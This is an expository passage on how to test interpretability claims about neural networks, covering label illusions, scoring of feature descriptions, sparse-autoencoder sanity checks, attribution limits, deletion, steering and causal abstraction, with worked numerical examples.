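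A label that fits a neuron on one kind of text can also fail on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. The top sentences from Quora were questions about what songs mean. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. Those from novels described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Each collection alone suggested a clear label, but the three labels were unrelated.

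To find out how common this is, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top-activating or random sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Sentences drawn at random | 29 | 14% |

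Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons. On average, each neuron also showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections in the study.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Within each collection, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the ten sentences furthest along the same direction in another collection may share a different meaning.

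Some directions kept part of their meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked pairs of neurons and words, and in 27% of them the word became steadily more common or rarer along the neuron's direction in the novels. This was true in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages for 7.4% of pairs. An investigator can look for stable cases by writing the label from one collection and testing it on another.

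### Scoring a description

In an early scoring method that OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, a language model reads a description of a feature and predicts how active the feature will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. People usually test on a mixture of random text and the examples that activate the feature most strongly. The feature is inactive on nearly all random text, so the description only has to separate the strongest activations from zero.

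Paulo and colleagues treat a feature's description as a classifier that predicts whether the feature is active. A false positive is a passage that fits the description but doesn't activate the feature, and a false negative is a passage that activates the feature but doesn't fit the description. Precision is the share of fitting passages that activate the feature. Recall is the share of activating passages that fit the description.

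The numbers in the next table are invented. A feature is active in 100 of 10,000 passages, and three people propose labels for it.

| Proposed label (invented data) | Passages that fit | Feature active in | Precision | Recall | Accuracy on a balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "return" | 30 | 27 | 90% | 27% | 63% |
| Going back to an earlier place or state | 100 | 80 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
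| Movement or change | 1,000 | 95 | 9.5% | 95% | 93% |

The last column comes from a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, a common design because active passages are rare. The label "movement or change" gets the best score, even though the feature is inactive in 905 of the 1,000 passages that fit the label. Those 905 are only 9% of the inactive passages, so a random sample contains few of them. To catch a label this broad, the investigator should deliberately include inactive passages that fit it.

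The two percentages are also easy to confuse. The 81% for the Arabic feature is the recall of the label "Arabic script", meaning the share of the feature's active tokens that are in Arabic script. It doesn't show how often Arabic script activates the feature. The feature is often inactive on the common prefix "al-", where a second Arabic feature is active instead.

Two of Paulo and colleagues' scoring methods expose different mistakes. In detection, a language model uses the description to predict whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. Suppose a feature responds to "the" in mathematical writing, as one of Bricken and colleagues' features does, and someone labels it "the word 'the'". That label could score well on fuzzing because it names the right token, but it would score badly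 on detection because most passages that contain "the" aren't about mathematics.

All of these scores concern the text that activates a feature, but a label might describe that text accurately and still give the wrong idea of how the feature affects the network's output. According to Paulo and colleagues, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) showed that the existing scores are a poor guide to whether a description predicts the effect of changing a neuron.

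The reverse also happens. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in the language model Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words to do with reputation, but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. Its detection score was 0.6. They therefore added a score for effects on output. The network writes one continuation normally and another while the investigator changes the feature's activation. A second model then estimates how probable the description is, given each continuation. The score is the average of

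log *p*(description | altered text) − log *p*(description | normal text).

If the altered text raises the probability from 1% to 4%, for example, that pair contributes log 4, or about 1.4. Investigators should compare features only at the same intervention strength, because a strong enough intervention can make a model repeat a single word. That output is easy to describe but shows little about how the model normally works.

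In an earlier, simpler check, Bricken and colleagues gave the language model Claude a description based on the text that activates a feature, and asked whether the feature would make a particular next token more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, against 50% for guessing. This is better evidence than a good fit to the activating text, because the autoencoder's training did not use the features' effects on output.

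### Interpretable features in untrained networks

Bricken and colleagues also ran their method on a copy of the network whose weights they had shuffled. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". They couldn't find sensible descriptions for the others.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on much larger networks. They used the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, in five versions:

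- the normal trained model;
- a model with every weight replaced by random numbers of similar size;
- the same, except that the trained word vectors stayed in place;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that "cat" never looked the same twice.

Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens at several layers of each version. Each autoencoder's dictionary had 64 times as many directions as the activations had dimensions, with 32 directions active at a time. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each dictionary, and Heap and colleagues scored the descriptions by fuzzing. The score is the probability that the scoring model rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would score 0.5.

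For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained versions. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of trained and random networks about equally well. A high average score therefore isn't evidence that a large network has learned the concepts in the labels.

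One feature from an untrained model was active on the token "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. The language model's description of it began "Nouns denoting people who train others, units or marks of measurement". Another feature, from a network with random weights, was active on the fragment "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov", and the language model described it as nouns and adjectives "found in various contexts". A random network gives each token a consistent pattern of activity, which an autoencoder can pick out. The language model then describes the feature in terms of meaning, although spelling alone explains when it is active.

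Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature that responds to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. It rose from layer to layer in the trained model but stayed low in the random models. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

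Defenders of sparse autoencoders emphasized this difference. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several participants blamed the scoring method. Single-token features are the easiest to describe, so they raise the average score for random networks, and one participant was willing to bet that the features of random networks are much worse. Another pointed out that researchers had been running this control since Bricken and colleagues' paper. Heap and colleagues largely agree, and say they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. They also cite an earlier study of chess in which autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in the trained networks.

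This defence is convincing about the features, but it means the average score no longer counts as evidence. One way to defend a particular label is to compare it with a list of tokens. If the feature is active exactly when the word "trainers" appears, searching the text for that word predicts the feature perfectly. The feature then fails Aaronson's test, just as a probe does when it performs no better than the raw input.

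### Do two dictionaries agree?

If a network has one correct list of features, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find much the same list. The research group EleutherAI trained two autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. About 53% of the features had a close counterpart in the other autoencoder. Many of the unmatched features were still interpretable, so an investigator who had trained only one autoencoder could have given them convincing names.

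Two dictionaries might share only some of their features even if all the features are real. If a network had 100,000 features and each dictionary had room for 50,000, each might find a different half. But larger dictionaries would then find more of the 100,000, so their overlap should increase with size. EleutherAI found that it decreased, which fits better with the view that there are many equally good ways to divide up the same activity, at least for the finer distinctions.

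Bricken and colleagues saw such divisions when they varied the dictionary's size. With 512 directions, they found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 they found three, and with 16,384 many more. They suspect that a small dictionary summarises a family of closely related features that a large one separates. Some features also stay much the same across models. When they trained a second language model from a different random start, its dictionary contained an Arabic-script feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first model's Arabic-script feature.

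An investigator can test a single claim about a feature by retraining the autoencoder several times and checking whether the feature comes back. A feature that returns each time is less likely to be an accident of one run. It may still have the wrong label, since a feature mislabelled "trainers" would probably come back too.

### Dictionaries of random directions

Heap and colleagues randomised the network, whereas Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, the dictionary's directions were random and fixed. In a second, each direction could move a limited distance from its random starting point. In a third, the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature stayed random, while the directions were free to change.

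They trained all of these on 500 million tokens at the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 directions in each dictionary. The table gives results for one popular type of autoencoder with about 160 directions active at a time.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Best single feature as a probe | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
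| Random fixed directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random fixed input weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

For the probing score, Korznikov and colleagues chose the feature that best separated examples of a concept from other text, and measured how accurately it predicted the concept, where chance is 0.50. The editing score comes from moving feature values between words, for instance from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model put Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language spoken there. On automatic descriptions, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the one whose directions stayed near their random starting values scored 0.88.

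The fully trained version did significantly better than the random versions in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The comparisons covered two models and several layers, with three training runs for each setting. Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the random versions "match" the trained one is therefore too strong.

The version that did best is also less random than it sounds, because training could turn each direction a long way towards something useful. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. That still allows a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen target at a right angle to the start, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

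The random directions that stayed fixed during training are a cleaner control. They do much worse at editing, but their probing score is close to that of fully trained features. That score may partly reflect selection, since choosing the best of 73,728 features after seeing the labels uses about 16 bits of information. Among so many random directions, some will match almost any common concept fairly well. A chosen feature's probing score therefore needs to beat that of the best feature from a random dictionary of the same size.

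Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the dictionary contains the right directions. In an easier test where all the directions were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9% of them. They present these results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself.

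### Attribution scores

The simplest attribution score is gradient saliency. For an output *f*(*x*), the score of input *i* is the slope ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ. For an image classifier, people often display these scores as a map in which the pixels with the steepest slopes are brightest.

A slope can be zero even when the input matters. Suppose *f*(*x*) is *x* up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At *x* = 2, the slope is 0, although the output would fall to 0 if *x* did. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, address this by adding up slopes along a straight path from a baseline *x*′, such as a black image, to the actual input:

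IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ (*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) dα.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores of all the inputs add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness.

Neither kind of score identifies a concept, as the rewired box with two switches shows. We can write its "at least one" lamp as *a* + *b* − *ab* and its "both" lamp as *ab*. On the straight path from a baseline with both switches off to both switches on, the slope for switch *a* at a fraction α of the way is 1 − α for the first lamp and α for the second. Both slopes average to ½, so integrated gradients give each switch a score of ½ for either lamp. The scores correctly show where the output came from, but they don't distinguish "at least one" from "both".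 A bright patch over a dog's ear in a saliency map has the same limitation. The classifier might be using the ear's shape, its colour or the texture of the fur, so the label "it recognises ears" is an interpretation that the map doesn't establish.

Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, start with a concept the investigator has chosen. To find out whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, the investigator trains a linear probe to tell striped images from random ones. The vector *v* points from the random side to the striped side. For an activation *h*, the slope of the zebra output along *v* is ∇*f*(*h*) · *v*. If the gradient is (2, −1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the slope is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" makes "zebra" more likely. The score is the share of zebra images with a positive slope. Kim and colleagues compare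 it with the scores of vectors trained on random images instead of examples of a concept.

The investigator still defines the concept by choosing examples. If the striped images are mostly black and white, *v* may point towards high contrast rather than stripes. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, later studies found that the scores can give very inconsistent explanations and depend heavily on which images define the concept.

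### Two limits on attribution

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. Since this destroys the classifier's ability to recognise anything, a map that explains its decisions ought to change. Plain gradient maps did change, but guided backpropagation, a popular variant that gives sharper pictures, produced almost the same maps after they had randomised the higher layers. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly assigned labels, and some methods again gave maps much like those from networks trained on the correct labels.

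Such maps can look convincing because they show the outlines in the image. A person who sees the outline of a bird concludes that the network relied on the bird. Adebayo and colleagues found that some of these maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which involves no trained network. Methods that multiply the slope by the input have a related problem. A pixel with a value of 0 always scores 0, so the image is visible in the map whatever the weights are.

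Passing this test shows only that the scores depend on the weights. In 2024, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that someone who knows only such scores may still do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves near a given input, for example whether raising one of the input's values would raise or lower the output. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each. Integrated gradients and the widely used method SHAP have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough, which holds for ordinary neural networks.

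For example, suppose a model has a single input *x*, and its output is 0 at the baseline *x* = 0 and 1 at the actual input *x* = 2. Any attribution method that satisfies completeness must give *x* a score of 1, the difference between the two outputs. One such model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while another's rises to 2 at *x* = 1 and then falls to 1. Both models get the same score, even though raising *x* slightly above 2 would increase the first output and decrease the second if these trends continue.

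The theorem doesn't imply that these scores always mislead people about real networks, or that no kind of attribution can answer the question. Plain gradients, which aren't complete, give the right answer here immediately. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on suitable inputs. For instance, one can find out what happens when *x* rises by raising it and checking the model's output.

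### Attribution graphs in language models

Researchers at Anthropic combined learned features with attribution in 2025. They trained a replacement for parts of a language model, with features much like those of a sparse autoencoder in place of the original neurons. For a single prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, removed the weak connections and drew the rest as a graph. In their best-known example, the model must complete a prompt with the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph has a path from "Dallas" through a group of features labelled "Texas" to the answer, "Austin".

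In such a graph, the arrows are attribution scores, and the names on the nodes are labels that people gave to features after looking at the text that activates them and at their effects on output. Either can be wrong even when the other is right. The scores come from the replacement model, which reproduces the original imperfectly, and the calculation holds fixed which words the model attends to. The researchers said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

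"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" tests its attribution graphs by changing features in the original model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". Replacing its "Texas" features with those for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". This result supports both the graph's arrow from the "Texas" features to the answer and the label "Texas", since that label predicts which city should replace Austin and a label such as "southern place names" does not.

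*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts this check with the one for natural language autoencoders, a newer method that doesn't use a dictionary. One model describes an activation in ordinary sentences, and another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The score measures how close the rebuilt activation is to the original. A description can score well while making a false statement about what the activation is for. If someone replaced a true account of its purpose with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording changed the rebuilt activation. The false description would score just as well if the reconstructor produced nearly the same activation from it. Changing the activation in the running model can distinguish the two accounts, because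 they imply different changes in what the model writes.

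## Testing by intervention whether the network uses the feature

Suppose a layer stores grammatical number twice, in two activations *a* and *b* that are equal on every input. The next layer multiplies *a* by 1 and *b* by 0. A probe that reads *b* is right every time and could pass every control on probes, yet *b* has no effect on the verb the network produces. Recording more activations wouldn't reveal this, because *a* and *b* never differ, but changing *b* alone while the network runs would, because the verb stays the same.

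The same problem arises when a third factor produces the correlation. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an activation that predicts whether a model will refuse a request, where an earlier layer may have computed something else that affects both. An intervention sets the activation independently of whatever normally produces it, so any change in the output must come from the activation.

### Three ways to change an activation

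The activation *h* = (2, 0, −1) from the first section has a component of 2 along the direction *v* = (0.6, 0, −0.8). The three common interventions each change that component and leave the part of *h* at right angles to *v* unchanged.

| Intervention | Formula | New activation | New measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0 |
| Steering with strength 3 | *h* + 3*v* | (3.8, 0, −3.4) | 5 |
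| Interchange with an input that measures −1 | *h* + (−1 − *h*·*v*)*v* | (0.2, 0, 1.4) | −1 |

Deletion tests whether the output depends on the information. Steering tests whether increasing the feature moves the output in the direction you would expect from its label. An interchange intervention tests whether a particular value has the effect expected under a proposed algorithm.

### Deletion and amnesic probing

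Deleting *b* in the opening example has no effect, even though the network uses grammatical number. To test whether a network uses a concept, and not just whether it uses one direction, an investigator has to delete every direction from which a probe could recover the concept.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by deleting information about it. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions it used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe beat guessing the most common label. They deleted the directions just before the layer that predicts words. With nothing deleted and the word to be predicted visible in the input, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

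| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | Same number of random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
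| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe can tell fairly well whether a word starts a phrase, but Elazar and colleagues found that deleting this information doesn't make BERT's predictions any worse. When they hid the word from BERT, as in its training, the deletion lowered accuracy only slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.5%. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion, though six is a small sample.

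The last column is needed because any large deletion does damage. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30. Elazar and colleagues therefore added a second control: they gave the deleted label back as an extra input and retrained the final layer. Word accuracy recovered fully for basic part of speech but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so deleting grammatical relations had removed other information too.

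*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties in the table. For two of the three, removing random directions now did more damage than removing the directions targeted by the original deletion method, so those results were not evidence that BERT used those properties.

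They then tried a gentler method, which takes the average activation for each label, subtracts the average for all other labels, and deletes only the resulting direction. For detailed part of speech, this meant deleting 45 directions instead of 765. A new probe could then recover almost nothing about the property, and word accuracy fell to 65.4%, while deleting 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. With LEACE, a method that provably removes everything a linear probe could use, accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 94.0% for the random control. This is much better evidence that BERT uses part of speech. They didn't have the data to retest phrase boundaries, but the original deletion there removed few directions, and its random control barely lowered accuracy.

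### Networks that compensate for deleted parts

A network may have been using something even if deleting it has little effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model (a layer that moves information between word positions), another attention layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might be expected to encourage such compensation.

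*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much later parts of a network compensate for removing individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. If a head directly adds 2 to the score of the next word, but removing it lowers the score by only 1.2, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.8. Averaged over a large sample of text, the network compensated for the removal of many heads in later layers, but the compensation was imperfect and varied from case to case.

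A network can compensate for a removed component without having a spare copy of the information. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave an apple to", three attention heads in the small language model GPT-2 copy "Mary" to the output. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that two later heads account for 39% of the compensation when these three are removed. Those two heads normally lower the score of words that earlier parts of the network have already made likely. Removing the three heads makes "Mary" less likely at that point, so the later two lower its score by less, which makes up for part of the loss.

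An investigator can check whether later parts of the network compensate for a deletion by comparing what each part contributes before and after it, or by deleting several parts together. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that the effects of deleting connections one at a time may not predict the effect of deleting them together. In Elazar and colleagues' experiment, little could compensate for the deletion because only the word-prediction layer came after it.

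The converse test keeps the proposed parts and replaces everything else with its activations on another input. If *m* is the network's preference for the right answer over the wrong one, Mueller and colleagues score the parts *C* by

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole network) − *m*(nothing)),

so that 1 means the parts alone reproduce the network's preference. They average the distance of *f* from 1 over sets of different sizes. On the "Mary and John" sentences in GPT-2, randomly chosen parts were 0.75 away on average and those chosen by the best method 0.02. Barez and colleagues recommend both tests, each with random parts of the same size for comparison, along with a check that behaviours the claim doesn't mention stay the same.

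### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation. If adding the "refusal" direction makes a model refuse harmless requests and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones, then later layers respond to that direction as we would expect from its label. Deletion alone can't show this, because it can only remove a behavior.

An accurate probe doesn't guarantee good steering. In the opening example, the probe that reads *b* is perfect, but adding to *b* does nothing. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which directions from accurate probes failed to steer models reliably. According to Mueller and colleagues, directions from sparse autoencoders also did poorly against simple baselines on AxBench, a steering benchmark.

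Steering can succeed by putting the network in a state it never reaches by itself, which weakens the result as evidence that the network uses the feature. This would be true of the experiment in the table above, which raised the measurement from 2 to 5, if no real input produced more than 3. An investigator can limit this problem by recording the range of values on ordinary text and staying within it.

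### Interchange interventions

In an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, the investigator runs the network on a source input and records part of its activation, then runs it on a base input and replaces the same part with the recorded value. Mueller and colleagues give one reason to prefer this method to adding noise or setting activations to zero: the replaced part only takes values that it has on some input.

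The main advantage of swapping a feature's value between inputs is that a proposed algorithm predicts the exact output of each swap. Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers by adding the units, storing a carry of 0 or 1, and adding the carry to the tens. For the base 17 + 25 the carry is 1, and for the source 30 + 47 it is 0. If a feature stores the carry, copying its value from the source to the base should change the base's answer from 42 to 32. If the model answers 77, the swap has transferred the source's whole answer rather than just the carry. If it answers 42, the feature isn't the carry, or the model doesn't rely on it alone.

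### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction offers a general definition, under which a network implements an algorithm if two procedures always give the same result. The first is to intervene on the network, run it, and translate the resulting state into the algorithm's terms. The second is to translate the intervention into those terms, apply it to the algorithm, and run the algorithm.

To state this formally, Geiger and colleagues describe both the network *L* and the algorithm *H* as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. Run(*L*) is the list of values that all the variables of *L* take when it runs. An intervention *i* replaces some of the rules with fixed values, which gives a changed model *L*ᵢ. Two maps connect the models. The map τ turns states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω turns interventions on the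 network into interventions on the algorithm. The requirement is that

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*))

for every intervention *i* that ω covers. In the simplest case, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of units, and a function turns the values of those units into a value of the variable. The mapping can ignore the remaining units.

Dehghani's equation requires only that the labels agree with the result of running the system, and the box with two lamps satisfied it. This definition, like Chalmers's condition on separate regions, also requires agreement when someone sets the intermediate steps by hand. How freely an investigator may choose the maps is a separate question.

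### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a network that takes two pairs of items and outputs "yes" if the items are equal in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. The natural algorithm has two intermediate variables, *B*₁ for "the first two items are equal" and *B*₂ for "the last two items are equal", and outputs "yes" when they have the same value.

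The network has four inputs (each 0 or 1), two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Every unit after the inputs takes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with 0. Each column below lists the weights into one unit.

```
W₁ =   1  -1   0   0      W₂ =   1  -1   1   0      W₃ =   1
      -1   1   0   0             1  -1   1   0             1
       0   0   1  -1            -1   1   0   1            -0.99
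       0   0  -1   1            -1   1   0   1            -0.99
```

The first hidden layer therefore computes

*H*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), *H*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), *H*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄), *H*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃).

When the first two inputs are equal, *H*₁ and *H*₂ are both 0; otherwise one of them is 1. Together they represent *B*₁, which is true when *H*₁ = *H*₂, and *H*₃ and *H*₄ represent *B*₂ in the same way.

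Let *p* = *H*₁ + *H*₂ and *q* = *H*₃ + *H*₄, so that *p* and *q* are 1 for an unequal pair and 0 for an equal one. The second hidden layer computes max(0, *p* − *q*), max(0, *q* − *p*), *p* and *q*, and the mapping ignores it. The first two of these add up to |*p* − *q*|, so the output is

*y* = max(0, |*p* − *q*| − 0.99*p* − 0.99*q*).

An output of 0 means "yes", and anything larger means "no". If exactly one pair is unequal, *y* = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and otherwise *y* = 0. The last two weights have to be negative because with +0.99, two unequal pairs would give 1.98, and the output would wrongly be "no".

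Now take (0, 0, 0, 1) as the base and (1, 0, 1, 1) as the source, and move *H*₁ and *H*₂ from the source to the base.

| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | no |
| Source (1, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | no |
| Base with *H*₁ and *H*₂ from the source | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | max(0, −1.98) = 0 | yes |

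The source has an unequal first pair, so the swap makes *B*₁ false. *B*₂ is already false in the base, so the two now match and the answer should be "yes" according to the algorithm. Neither input produces that answer by itself, so the swap can't have succeeded by copying the source's answer.

One successful swap doesn't prove that the algorithm is an abstraction of the network, but here we can cover every case. Everything after the first hidden layer depends only on *p* and *q*, and any swap of these groups produces one of the four combinations of their values. The output is right for all four.

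The test also rejects wrong mappings, such as one in which *H*₁ alone stands for *B*₁. With the base (1, 0, 0, 0) and the source (0, 1, 0, 0), the first pair is unequal in both, so if that mapping were right, copying *H*₁ from the source into the base would leave the answer at "no". But *H*₁ is 1 in the base and 0 in the source, so copying it makes the whole first hidden layer 0, and the network answers "yes".

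### Distributed alignment search

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a tiny example. A network computes "*a* and *b*", where *a* and *b* are 0 or 1, with two hidden units:

*h*₁ = 0.94*a* − 0.34*b*, *h*₂ = 0.34*a* + 0.94*b*.

The network answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8, which happens only when *a* and *b* are both 1. If *h*₁ stores *a*, copying its value from the source input (1, 1) into the base input (0, 1) should change the answer to "true". But the sum is then 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers "false".

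The mistake is in the choice of coordinates. The hidden units hold *a* and *b* rotated by 20 degrees, so rotating back gives

0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂ = *a*, −0.34*h*₁ + 0.94*h*₂ = *b*.

If we swap the first of these new coordinates and rotate again, the hidden units become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network correctly outputs "true".

Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. It starts with a random one, rotates the activations for a base input and a source input, replaces some of the base's new coordinates with the source's, and reverses the rotation. The network then finishes its computation, and gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to bring the output closer to the algorithm's prediction. The final score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted output.

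They trained a three-layer network on the task with two pairs, using random vectors as the items, until it was always right, even on vectors it hadn't seen. The table gives the best of three searches for a network with 16 units per layer, with eight new coordinates for each variable. The scores come from the same pairs of inputs used in the search. The two methods without a rotation could use only whole units.

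| Proposed variables and method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities, learned rotation | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Both equalities, units closest to that rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Both equalities, best group of units in a direct search | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Identity of the first item, learned rotation | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The first layer matches the algorithm perfectly, but only in the rotated coordinates. By the third layer the score is at chance, presumably because the network has already combined the two equalities into an answer. The last row tests an alternative algorithm, which stores the first item and does the rest of the computation at the end. It would also solve the task, but the network doesn't implement it.

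A perfect score doesn't prove that the label is right. In the same paper, a version of BERT judged whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word, as "in a taxi" implies "in a car". The search found a variable in layer 9 for whether the first word implies the second, with an accuracy of 1.00. But a second rotation could split that variable almost perfectly (0.98) into separate parts that store the identity of each word. At that layer, BERT was storing the two words and had not yet computed the relation between them. The same attempt to split the equality network's variable scored only 0.51, so that network had computed equality.

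### Choosing inputs, layers and dimensions

Which claims a test can tell apart depends on the input pairs. In a multiple-choice question, a model might store the position of the right answer or its letter. Suppose the base question offers the letters A to D and the source question offers W to Z, with the second option correct in the source. Copying the stored position from the source into the base should make the model answer B, while copying the stored letter should make it answer X. If both questions used A to D, either copy would give B, and the test couldn't show whether the model stores the position or the letter.

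The choice of pairs also determines what an intervention with no effect would score. In Mueller and colleagues' addition test, half of the pairs are random. In about half of those, the base and source have the same carry, so the answer should stay the same. In the other half of the test, only the carry differs (as in 17 + 75 and 11 + 71), so the answer should always change. An intervention with no effect would therefore score about 25% on this test, and about 50% on their test of facts about cities.

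They also leave out inputs that the model gets wrong. This makes the predictions clear, but the scores therefore provide no evidence about misrepresentation, Harding's third condition.

Investigators usually choose the layer and word position by trying all the layers and a few likely positions. They then need to confirm the best score on new inputs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) adds that the mapping only has to cover states that some input produces, which limits the swaps an investigator can interpret.

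Swapping too few dimensions misses part of the variable. In the equality network, one coordinate per variable gave 0.88, two gave 0.97 and eight gave 1.00. Swapping too many dimensions moves other information as well, and swapping the whole activation at a late layer just moves the answer. Researchers can detect this with pairs of inputs for which something else should stay the same. For example, if a swap is supposed to change a city's continent, the model should still name the original city's language.

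### Results on a shared benchmark

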